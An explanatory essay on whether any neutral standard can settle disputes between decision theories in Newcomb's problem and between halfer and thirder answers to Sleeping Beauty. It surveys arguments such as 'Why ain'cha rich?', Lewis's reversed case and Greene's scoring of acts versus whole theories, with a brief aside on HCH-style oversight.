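# Is there a neutral way to judge decision theories and anthropic principles?

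## Newcomb's problem, Sleeping Beauty and what a neutral standard would have to be

Decision theory studies what it is rational for someone to choose, given what they believe and want. The related subject of anthropic reasoning studies what someone should believe when they are unsure who, where or when they are. Each has a famous puzzle that competent people answer differently despite starting from the same facts. In decision theory it is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and introduced in print by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. In anthropic reasoning it is Sleeping Beauty, which philosophers have debated since 2000.

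People on both sides of Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty like to argue from results. They say that followers of one theory end up with more money, or that people who accept one probability win their bets. These arguments need a way to measure results, but the measures are about as controversial as the theories, which raises the question of whether any measure could be fair to both sides.

### Newcomb's problem

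A person faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor who is usually right about such things forecast the choice earlier, then put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. The predictor has since left. The person knows all this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

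| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The reason to take both boxes is that the lower row is $1,000 better in each column, while the reason to take only one is that nearly everybody ends up in the top left or the bottom right. Philosophers have argued about which choice is rational for more than fifty years without agreeing.

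Both sides accept that reading down the columns is not always legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He overlooks the fact that studying makes passing more likely. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a similar case. A student has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she studies, she misses out on fun, and values passing at 1 and failing at −8. If she has fun instead, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. When each outcome is weighted by its probability given the act, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, even though not studying is better in each column.

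So the columns of a decision table must be independent of the acts, but independence can mean two things. In Newcomb's problem the contents of the box are causally independent of the choice, because nothing the person does now can alter them. But they are not probabilistically independent of it, because anyone who learned the choice would learn a good deal about the contents. Each camp thinks the other is repeating the student's mistake.

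The two oldest theories correspond to the two readings. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Write A for an act, K for a hypothesis about the things the act cannot influence, P for the chooser's degree of belief and u for the value of an outcome:

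EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A & K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A & K)

Each sum runs over all the hypotheses K. In David Lewis's version of CDT, K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend causally on the present act. Newcomb's problem needs only two: the million is in the box whatever I do, or the box is empty whatever I do. The formulas differ only in that EDT uses the probability of K given the act, while CDT uses the unconditional probability of K.

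Suppose the chooser thinks the predictor is 90% reliable, whichever act is in question. EDT then gives:

V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For CDT, let p be the chooser's credence, or degree of belief, that the box is full:

U(one-box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

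Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whatever the value of p, so a person who is nearly sure the box is full gets the same advice as a person who is nearly sure it is empty. EDT's answer depends only slightly on the predictor's reliability. With these payoffs, the two acts tie at a reliability of 50.05%, and EDT favours one-boxing above that.

Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, puts the contrast in plain words: an evidentialist takes the action that gives the best news about the world, and a causalist takes the one that does most to improve it. Causalists have a vivid way of pressing their side, which Schwarz's textbook also gives. Imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. If it is empty she will advise taking both boxes, and if it is full she will advise the same, so the chooser knows her advice without hearing it. One-boxers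 point to the people who have already played, most of whom left with a million if they took one box and with a thousand if they took two. (The usual causalist reply is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality.)

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a Newcomb problem, so two people could accept the same scoring measure and still apply it to different cases. Gallow finds that contributors to a single volume use the name inconsistently. José Luis Bermúdez counts something as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. He doubts that realistic cases qualify, because a well-informed chooser would already have the available evidence about the prediction and would learn nothing more about it from the act. Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that the chooser should regard one-boxing as causing the earlier prediction, in which case even CDT recommends one-boxing. The calculations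 above assume a narrower case, in which the choice has no causal influence on the prediction and the chooser has no inside information about what the predictor expected.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third theory, in which an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. In the standard problem, functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box, as EDT does. The two theories disagree when both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects that the person, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose the person does see two full boxes. Their choice can give no further evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000. FDT still recommends one box, because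 it considers what the procedure should output on seeing full boxes and supposes that the prediction varies with that output. With a 90% accurate predictor, a procedure that leaves the $1,000 is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100, because in the remaining 10% of cases the big box is empty and the person takes the $1,000. A procedure that takes both is worth $101,000. To a causalist, taking one box here still looks like giving up $1,000 in plain view. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody has a general method for distinguishing what depends on a procedure's output from what merely correlates with it.

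### Sleeping Beauty

The second puzzle concerns self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with a story from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket looking for the shopper with the torn sack and eventually realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he had lacked the self-locating belief that he was the one making it.

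*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) set out the puzzle philosophers now debate. In the usual telling, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be at that point.

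The shortest argument for 1/2 is that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, when she was already certain she would wake, so waking gives her no new information. The shortest argument for 1/3 is that if the experiment is run 100 times, there will be about 150 wakings, of which about 50 follow heads. *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (Winkler, 2017), a mathematician's survey of the debate, uses the customary names "halfers" and "thirders" for the two camps. Halfers reply that we should count coin tosses, half of which land heads, and that asking Beauty twice after tails doesn't affect how the coin lands.

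Elga also argues for 1/3 without using long runs or bets. On waking, Beauty is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so the two tails situations deserve equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after Monday's waking, and her credence that a fair coin yet to be tossed will land heads should be 1/2. So heads and Monday deserves the same credence as tails and Monday, and all three situations get 1/3.

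A halfer has to reject a step. David Lewis assigned a credence of 1/2 to heads and Monday, and 1/4 to each of the tails situations. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads then rises to 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even though it's possible that nobody has tossed the coin yet. Winkler thinks this position is hard to maintain. "Double-halfers" keep their credence at 1/2 both before and after learning that it is Monday, but they need an unorthodox account of how learning the day affects belief. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) holds that halfers and thirders are both wrong and offers a hybrid of the two views.

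Bostrom and Ćirković state the two general rules behind these numbers in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class, meaning the observers one counts as relevantly like oneself. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one should, other things equal, take one's existence as a reason to favour hypotheses with many observers over hypotheses with few.

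SSA and SIA can be applied to Beauty by treating each waking as an observer. Under SSA, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, and the 1/2 for tails is split equally between Monday and Tuesday. SIA, in its usual proportional form, multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of observers it contains. Heads then has a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3. *Self-Indication Assumption*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates SIA with a coin that creates one observer on heads and two on tails, which has the same arithmetic.

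SSA's answer of 1/2 depends on the reference class containing only Beauty's wakings. If the class also includes thousands of other people's wakings, the answer approaches 1/3, because a random draw from the larger class is about twice as likely to pick one of Beauty's wakings if she wakes twice as it is if she wakes once.

### Conditions for neutrality

A success criterion is a rule for saying which of two decision theories, or two rules for belief, did better in a given case. Suppose two parents disagree about which of two schools is better. One school has the best exam results in town, while the other admits weaker pupils and raises their marks by more. The first parent thinks the school with the better results is obviously better, and the second thinks the same of the school that teaches pupils more. Both criteria are definite. But if the first parent offers the exam results as proof,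 this begs the question, because only someone who already accepts the conclusion has reason to accept the criterion.

The parents could compare the schools fairly if both filled their places by lottery for a few years. The pupils would then be alike on entry, and the parents could agree beforehand to go by the results. In Newcomb's problem, a lottery could assign people either their acts or their whole decision theories, and each side would accept one of these lotteries and object to the other. If the lottery assigns acts, the predictor can no longer foresee them, and one-boxers would object that the correlation they rely on is gone. If it assigns decision theories before the prediction, the one-boxers get rich, but two-boxers would object that the lottery has influenced what went into the box, which the person standing in front of it cannot do.

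A neutral standard, then, is a success criterion that meets three conditions:

1. One can state it without using the disputed rule.
2. Each side can accept it before knowing the verdict.
3. It separates the rival answers.

The second condition must require each side to have reasons for accepting the criterion that don't depend on the answer it gives. Requiring ignorance of that answer wouldn't work, because in puzzles this small anyone can work it out in a minute or two.

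A standard can easily meet some of the conditions but not all. Everybody can accept the axioms of consistency, for example, but they don't settle whether EDT, CDT or FDT is right. An agent following any of these theories maximises expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers all three, since its axioms leave open how an agent should imagine the results of acting differently. The laws of probability don't settle Sleeping Beauty either, since Lewis's 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and Elga's 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 both add up to 1. A head count of experts would separate the answers, and Winkler does judge the thirder view to be dominant, but a halfer who thinks the majority is mistaken has no reason to accept the majority as the test.

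Dominance is a more serious candidate. One act dominates another if it is never worse, whatever the state of the world, and sometimes better. Two-boxing passes this test, which needs no probabilities, but so does the lazy student's plan. To exclude that plan, the criterion must specify which states count as independent of the act, which is what EDT and CDT disagree about. Yudkowsky and Soares show that each theory can have its own dominance principle. Two-boxing dominates if we hold the box's contents fixed while varying the act, but one-boxing dominates if we hold fixed the link between the agent's procedure and the prediction. They compare the causalist's version to imagining that a working calculator gives a different answer to 6288 + 1048 while the sum stays the same. A causalist will object that a person choosing between boxes doesn't seem much like a calculator. Even so, dominance "doesn't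 afford us a neutral criterion", because it fails the first condition. Counting fails in the same way in Sleeping Beauty. Fifty heads-wakings out of 150 wakings is a third and fifty heads out of 100 tosses is a half, but the count doesn't determine which total to divide by.

Neutrality also matters to anyone who hopes to hand hard questions to an idealised process of deliberation. The best-known example is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a human answers a question with help from copies of that human, who may consult further copies, and so on without end. HCH is meant to make precise what a person would judge after all the thinking and help they could want. Nobody can run such a process, so any real version would be an approximation, and an overseer, the person or system that judges the answers, would have to decide whether they were right. For many questions the overseer can check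 the answer directly, by multiplying together the proposed factors of a large number or by waiting to see whether a weather forecast was correct. But for answers such as "take one box" in Newcomb's problem or "one third" in Sleeping Beauty, the verdict depends on the overseer's own standard. An overseer who applies CDT's version of dominance will reject "take one box", while one who goes by the winnings of past players will accept it, and neither has to look at the reasoning. Each has only checked whether the process agrees with the overseer. With a neutral standard, an overseer who disliked the answer could still find out whether it came from a good argument or from a fault in the approximation.

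## The argument that one-boxers end up richer

The best-known argument for one-boxing appeals to what players of Newcomb's problem take home. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and that a great many people play. The argument then runs:

1. One-boxers leave with $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000).
2. Two-boxers leave with $11,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000).
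3. So one-boxers end up far richer, on average, than two-boxers.
4. Anyone facing the boxes knows this before choosing.
5. So it is irrational to take both boxes.

If the argument works, it also refutes CDT. Philosophers call it "Why ain'cha rich?", after one-boxers' taunt to two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Hardly anyone disputes the first four lines. The averages follow from the description of the predictor, so no experiment is needed. The fourth line excludes luck. Winning the lottery doesn't show that buying the ticket was rational, but a lottery win is unforeseeable, and anyone can foresee that two-boxers will mostly leave with $1,000. The dispute is about the last step, which infers that two-boxers are irrational from the fact that they are foreseeably poorer.

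Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard causalist reply in 1978. If someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, then irrational people will get rich, but their wealth is no evidence about how to choose. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), agreed that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". By the time a typical two-boxer chose, the million was not available, so they took $1,000 rather than nothing. A typical one-boxer chose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and took the smaller sum. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the "opportunity defence" of CDT.

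### Does the argument assume EDT?

At least one version of the argument is circular. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells considers a version whose premises are that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. "Expected return" here means the payoffs weighted by their probabilities given the act, which is how EDT values acts. The second premise is therefore EDT itself, and a causalist has no reason to grant it.

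Wells thinks one-boxers do better to use an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer than people who follow CDT, and supposedly the best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't. A causalist can accept that EDT's followers end up richer without accepting EDT, so the two sides can at least discuss why this happens.

Wells then describes a case in which the same kind of explanation is plainly wrong. In "Bluecomb", the boxes are as before, but yesterday an observer looked at the player and put the million in the opaque box if the player's eyes seemed to be blue. Once a month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue nearly always gets $1,000,000 and Green nearly always gets $1,000. Yet Blue is choosing badly, because the million is there due to Blue's eyes and Blue leaves $1,000 behind every time.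 If most one-boxers in Bluecomb happened to have blue eyes, a theory that recommended one-boxing there would be giving bad advice even though its followers were rich.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans people's brains and fills the box if it finds a certain neural property, E. One-boxers tend to have E and two-boxers tend to lack it. Wells thinks E then explains the one-boxers' riches just as eye colour explains Blue's, so we don't need to suppose that one-boxers choose well.

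But Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem in a way that matters to one-boxers. Players in Bluecomb know their own eye colour, so their choice gives them no new evidence about the box, and EDT recommends two-boxing, as Wells notes. Players in Newcomb's problem don't know whether they have E, and choosing one box is good evidence that they do. A one-boxer can grant that E explains the money and still hold that one should do whatever is good evidence of having E. Bluecomb is therefore a good defence for someone who already takes both boxes, but it gives a one-boxer little reason to switch.

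### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

The causalist's reply has a similar weakness. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing rather than irrationality as such. A predictor who paid people for being irrational would pose a very different problem. Greene reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that the predictor rewards one-boxing, and that one-boxing happens to be irrational. On that reading, the reply relies on a separate argument that one-boxing is irrational. Greene would rather judge whole decision theories than single acts, but thinks that people who judge acts by their effects should accept that rational people end up worse off here.

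Yudkowsky and Soares explain when it is legitimate to reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. If a predictor enriched exactly the people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, we could fairly dismiss their success, because we know from other problems that their rule is terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares think one could dismiss EDT's success in the same way, because they believe EDT also fails elsewhere. For example, if a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, standard EDT advises against smoking, although smoking does no harm. But they say the reply begs the question as a stand-alone argument against a new theory, because people are arguing about whether one-boxing is rational. They add that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what he expects them to do. In their view, Newcomb's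 problem puts two-boxers at a disadvantage, rather than rational agents.

A causalist can answer that the dominance argument is meant to show that one-boxing is irrational, and that the reply only explains why irrational people end up richer. This is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept the dominance argument.

### Lewis's search for a reversed case

Lewis saw this difficulty and tried to overcome it. He asked whether everyone, including one-boxers, should agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. The obvious way to show this would be to reverse Newcomb's problem, so that the predictor enriched people for doing what EDT counts as irrational and one-boxers had to explain why they weren't rich.

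Suppose, then, that the predictor changes sides. He announces that he will leave a million if and only if he predicts the act that EDT counts as irrational, whichever that is. If EDT counts neither act as irrational, he will never leave a million. Let x be the chooser's probability that the million is there given that they take one box, and y the probability that it is there given that they take both. EDT favours one-boxing when x × $1,000,000 is greater than y × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which means when x is greater than y + 0.001. There are three possibilities:

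| Suppose that | EDT then counts as irrational | Given the predictor's policy |
|---|---|---|
| x < y + 0.001 | one-boxing | x is near 1 and y near 0 |
| x = y + 0.001 | neither act | x and y are both 0 |
| x > y + 0.001 | two-boxing | x is near 0 and y near 1 |

The last column contradicts the first in every row, so the reversed problem is impossible. If the predictor convinces people that he will richly reward an act, doing it becomes excellent news, and EDT recommends it. People who are irrational by EDT's standard can therefore get rich only if they don't expect to, whereas two-boxers in the original problem expect to be poor.

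Someone suggested to Lewis that the problem is possible after all. A follower of EDT might think, "I am going to do the rational thing, so there is almost certainly no million for me, so I should take both boxes and get my thousand." If they are certain they won't take just one box, x is undefined and the first row no longer leads to a contradiction. Lewis answered that someone who is still deliberating can't already be certain what they will do.

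He concluded, with regret, that the debate was a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently think the one-boxers' riches prove nothing and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

His proof covers only rewards that the chooser expects at the moment of choice, and later philosophers have looked for reversed cases that it doesn't cover. *Why ain'cha rich?*, by Schwarz, describes one from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before people bet, a perfect predictor tells them whether they are going to win their bet. The Red Sox bet pays more if they are going to win and loses less if they are going to lose, so EDT recommends it either way. CDT recommends the Yankees. Someone who always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents a game (0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2), and someone who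 always bets on the Red Sox loses an average of 70 cents.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, raise two objections to Arntzenius's argument. Wells also thinks the argument is subtly unsound, but offers his own two-stage case against EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds a signalling game in which EDT predictably does worse than some versions of CDT, and concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from riches. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a prisoner who may soon face torture. Under EDT, he should pay a dollar to rig a warning light, even though this won't prevent the torture. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that their calculation is open to some of the same disputes as Sleeping Beauty.

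### Who faced the same choice?

The Yankees case also shows how an evidentialist can resist. According to Schwarz, Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* counts only what the chooser can foresee from their own evidence. A bettor who knows that they will win can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and $1 from the Yankees, so EDT hasn't recommended the foreseeably worse bet. The same answer works when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, because a person who sees an empty box can't foresee getting a million from it, whatever they do.

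Schwarz objects that this argument is circular because it judges a decision rule by its expected payoff at the time of choice, using probabilities conditional on the act, as EDT does. If we just count winnings instead, the argument is no longer circular, but it also supports CDT, whose followers win more in the Yankees case.

Schwarz thinks the difficulty is deciding which people faced the same choice. Suppose a host offers causalists a five-star menu and offers evidentialists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists will eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT. Ahmed groups people by the information they had when they chose, which makes one-boxers richer in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz would group them by the facts outside their control, including what was in the opaque box, which makes two-boxers richer by $1,000. Followers of FDT seem to treat everybody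 who plays the transparent game as facing the same choice, whatever they see in the boxes, and FDT does best under that grouping. Schwarz admits he can't justify his own grouping without begging the question, and he thinks the others can't justify theirs either.

Other philosophers explain the deadlock by starting from a condition that both sides could accept. We should compare two people's winnings only if their circumstances were alike, apart from their decisions and whatever those decisions made a difference to. This rules out the comparison between Blue and Green, since nobody's choice of boxes makes a difference to their eyes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice makes a difference to what is in the box if making a difference means providing evidence of something, but not if it means causing something. The argument from riches therefore works only for people who have already rejected the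 causal reading, which amounts to rejecting CDT. A causalist who defined "making a difference" causally and then derived CDT from that definition would also be arguing in a circle.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden thought they had found a version of the argument that avoids the deadlock. Houdini, who predicts perfectly, fills three crates according to which one he expects a person to take. People who take crate A get $1,000,000 and people who take crate C get nothing. Crate B pays more than A if Houdini predicted A, and otherwise pays the same, so a causalist can be sure they won't take A, and therefore that Houdini didn't predict A. With that ruled out, C pays more than B if Houdini predicted B, and otherwise pays the same, so the causalist takes C. This choice does very badly on the evidential comparison but only ties on the causal one, because a person who takes C faces three empty crates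 and would have got nothing anyway. Hare and Hedden argue that there is no stalemate, since neither comparison puts C ahead. But a tie is enough for the causalist to answer the charge of choosing badly, because the choice lost them no money.

Ahmed attacks the opportunity defence with an example from the debate about free will, of a kind that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt invented. A surgeon named Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects a brain pattern that always comes before a decision to vote for McCain, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

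Ahmed then changes the case in two steps. First, Black interferes with the voting machine instead of with Jones. If the pattern appears, Black makes both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can now press the McCain button, but he still has no opportunity to vote for McCain. Second, the buttons pay money. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing, but if the pattern appears, Black adds a million dollars whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. By parallel reasoning, Jones has an opportunity to press M, but no opportunity to press M without getting the million. It seems to follow that he had an opportunity to get the million and can't complain that he never had one.

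Ahmed claims only that if Black takes away Jones's opportunity in the voting case, the opportunity defence fails in the money case. A causalist can deny that Black takes away Jones's opportunity, or can say that Jones had no opportunity to press M because the pattern hadn't appeared. Still, the argument is unusually fair, because people can form a view about Jones's vote without having one about Newcomb's problem.

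### Getting money and earning it

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* explores whether causalists who reject the one-boxer's way of measuring success have one of their own. The paper uses a dialogue between Erica, who took one box and won a million, and Chloe, who took both and won a thousand. The predictor is 90% reliable. Erica thinks people choose rationally if nobody else facing the same choice would expect to make more over the long run. Chloe agrees that rationality must have something to do with riches, and makes four attempts to explain the connection.

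Chloe first proposes comparing both acts over a single long run, the one she would expect to face as a two-boxer. The million is there in 10% of the rounds, so taking both boxes averages $101,000 and taking one averages $100,000. Erica reminds her of a game with two doors, in which an 80% reliable predictor puts $100 behind whichever door he expects the player not to choose. A player who always chooses black averages $20 a round, but would have averaged $80 in the same long run by choosing white. The reverse is true for a player who always chooses white, so by Chloe's proposal both choices are wrong.

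Chloe next suggests choosing between the two doors at random with equal odds, which she thinks would earn $50 a round. But if the predictor can foresee which door she will pick, she still gets $20. Her third proposal is to score people as if nobody could predict them, and Erica answers with a game involving two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the player to take Y. Someone following Chloe's proposal would take X seven times out of eight and average $11.25 a round, while Erica would make $20 by always taking Y. Chloe concedes that she can't learn much about how she would do against a predictor from how rich she would be if nobody could predict her.

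Her last proposal is to stop trying to equalise opportunities and judge each choice only by how much more or less it brings than the alternative would have in the same circumstances. Two-boxing adds $1,000 and one-boxing gives up $1,000. Each door gives up $60 on average, so either is acceptable. In the envelope game, taking X gives up $10 and taking Y gives up $70, so Chloe would take X, even though people who take X average only $10. She says the sign of rationality is creating wealth rather than having it. Somebody who inherits a fortune and invests it badly may still be richer than a good investor who inherited nothing.

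This gives causalists a definite measure of success, so they needn't say that money is irrelevant. But to find out what a choice earned, we have to ask what the person would have had if they had chosen differently with the same money in the boxes. Erica and Chloe don't reach agreement on what Erica's choice earned. Erica says she gave up the thousand to get the million. Chloe replies that the million was there either way. Erica agrees that leaving the thousand didn't *cause* the million to be there, but she thinks she can take credit for the million because leaving the thousand was evidence that it was there.

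### Envying someone else's choice

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this kind of accounting. In the essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he argues that rational agents should win, and that they should never envy another person's mere choice. You might reasonably envy someone's genes if a powerful being rewarded people for them. But Newcomb's predictor rewards people only for what they will choose, whatever their genes or reasoning, and anyone can choose one box. Yudkowsky's advice is "Just do the act you envy." He also imagines a case where an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, the transparent box holds a deflector that works 10% of the time, and the opaque box may hold one that always works. He asks whether you would still take both boxes and comfort yourself that you had been reasonable.

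The essay quotes a causalist answer from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In Joyce's version of the problem, a psychologist offers people $1,000 on a Monday. The Friday before, he paid $1,000,000 into the bank account of anyone he thought would refuse. Irene refuses the $1,000 and Rachel takes it. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse. Joyce says Rachel can answer yes, because she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing Irene's choice.

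Yudkowsky thinks Rachel does envy Irene's choice, since the only thing she lacks is a disposition to choose differently. But if Rachel had refused the money on Monday with nothing in her account, she would have gone home with nothing. In her view, she envies the prediction the psychologist made about Irene on Friday. She could even accept the rule against envying mere choices and claim to follow it. The rule therefore distinguishes one-boxers from two-boxers only once we decide whether a different choice on Monday would come with a different prediction on Friday, which is the original disagreement.

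The appeal to results also gets some of its force from how one tells the story. In Elga's (2019) short play *Newcomb University*, a prospective donor called Ms Neutra visits two decision theorists. One of them, Professor Causey, keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets that predict whether he will touch them. If an outlet has predicted that he will, he gets a shock if he touches it and a slightly worse one if he doesn't. If it has predicted that he won't, he hears a pleasant tune if he touches it and nothing happens if he doesn't. So whatever the outlet has predicted, he is better off touching it. But he gets a shock every time, and nobody has ever heard the tune. Visitors who ignore the outlets walk by unharmed.

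Professor Evidentia, by contrast, wants to shock Neutra once with a stun gun, for Neutra's own good. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and it gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia wouldn't. Shocking Neutra now is therefore evidence that she gets one shock in total rather than twenty. Neutra remembers what happened last week and tries to tell Evidentia, who covers her ears because she would no longer want to fire if she knew.

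Neutra decides that both professors are mad. Elga points out that they face the same decision apart from superficial details, so anyone who thinks Causey should leave the outlets alone should also think Evidentia should fire. He suspects that the details mislead us in at least one of the scenes. For example, we may half-believe that the outlets are ordinary, whatever Causey tells us. He thinks each camp has to explain why the other answer is so tempting, as well as give an attractive argument for its own.

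## Whether to score acts or whole decision theories

In the argument about riches, each side accuses the other of comparing the wrong people. Medical researchers have a similar worry when they test a drug, because patients who take it may differ in other ways from patients who don't. They deal with this by running experiments in which they change one thing (the drug), measure another (the patient's health) and try to stop everything else from interfering.

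Greene proposes to treat decision theory in the same way. The experimenter changes either the act or the decision theory, then measures how well people do by their own standards. These are thought experiments, because the description of a problem such as Newcomb's specifies how often each kind of player gets each payoff. Greene takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and offered a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, and two people who choose at random will match half the time. But most people say heads, and if four in five do, two strangers will match 68% of the time. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such games is a rational rule, however people justify it. Greene likewise wants decision theorists to work out the results first and look for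 foundations afterwards.

### Three experiments

The experimenter first has to make the chooser's beliefs true. In Nozick's original version of the problem, the chooser has enormous confidence in the predictor, but that confidence doesn't determine what anyone wins. If the predictor were a fraud who always left the opaque box empty, one-boxers would get nothing and two-boxers would get $1,000. Greene therefore stipulates that the chooser's beliefs are accurate. If she thinks the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, then in the experiment it is. He thinks people who say that one-boxers end up richer have always assumed this. He argues that a theory shouldn't lose marks because its followers believe something false, just as a flu treatment shouldn't lose marks for failing to cure people who only think they have flu. He also gives the players unlimited thinking power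 and rules out payoffs that depend on which theory a player uses.

The experimenter must then choose what to vary and what to hold fixed. Greene describes three ways of doing this:

| What the experimenter does | Verdict with an opaque box | Verdict with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the act and holds the prediction fixed | Two-box | Two-box |
| Records the average winnings from each act | One-box | Two-box |
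| Changes the decision theory before the prediction | One-box | One-box |

In the causal experiment on acts, the experimenter controls for everything the act can't influence, including the prediction. Two-boxing then adds $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty, and whether or not the players can see into the boxes.

An evidentialist would rather let the prediction vary and record how much money people receive. With an opaque box, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Greene calls this experiment nonstandard because it tests for a correlation, while most experiments test for an effect, but he doubts this will trouble evidentialists. With transparent boxes, an evidentialist compares only people who saw the same contents, and two-boxers receive $1,000 more.

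The last experiment changes the decision theory a person uses, early enough for the predictor to take account of it. If the theory recommends one-boxing, the predictor usually fills the box. The averages are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but now they also hold when the boxes are transparent, as long as the one-boxing theory says to leave the $1,000 whatever is in the other box.

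Greene thinks that, from a causal point of view, people disagree over Newcomb's problem because one side is asking about the effects of acts and the other about the effects of decision theories, not because they define expected utility differently. So a person can favour one-boxing while caring only about effects.

This view differs from EDT in the case of a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The experimenter can change what a person does or which theory they use, but neither change affects who has the lesion. A theory that forbids smoking deprives its followers of the pleasure of smoking without preventing any cancer. Scoring decision theories by their effects therefore supports smoking, even though simply comparing how smokers and non-smokers fare would count against it.

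Scoring theories can also give an answer when an experiment on acts is hard to set up. In "Death in Damascus", Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and is waiting for him there. Once the man settles on either city, he has reason to think that Death is there and that the other city would be safer, so the experimenter has no stable prediction to hold fixed. Ahmed supposes that the man can pay $1 to let a coin choose the city, and that Death can't predict the coin. About half of the people who pay survive, and nearly all of the others die. Greene concludes that we want a theory that says to pay. Scoring acts doesn't clearly support this, because going to Damascus after paying for the coin seems to have the same effects as going there without paying, except for the lost dollar.

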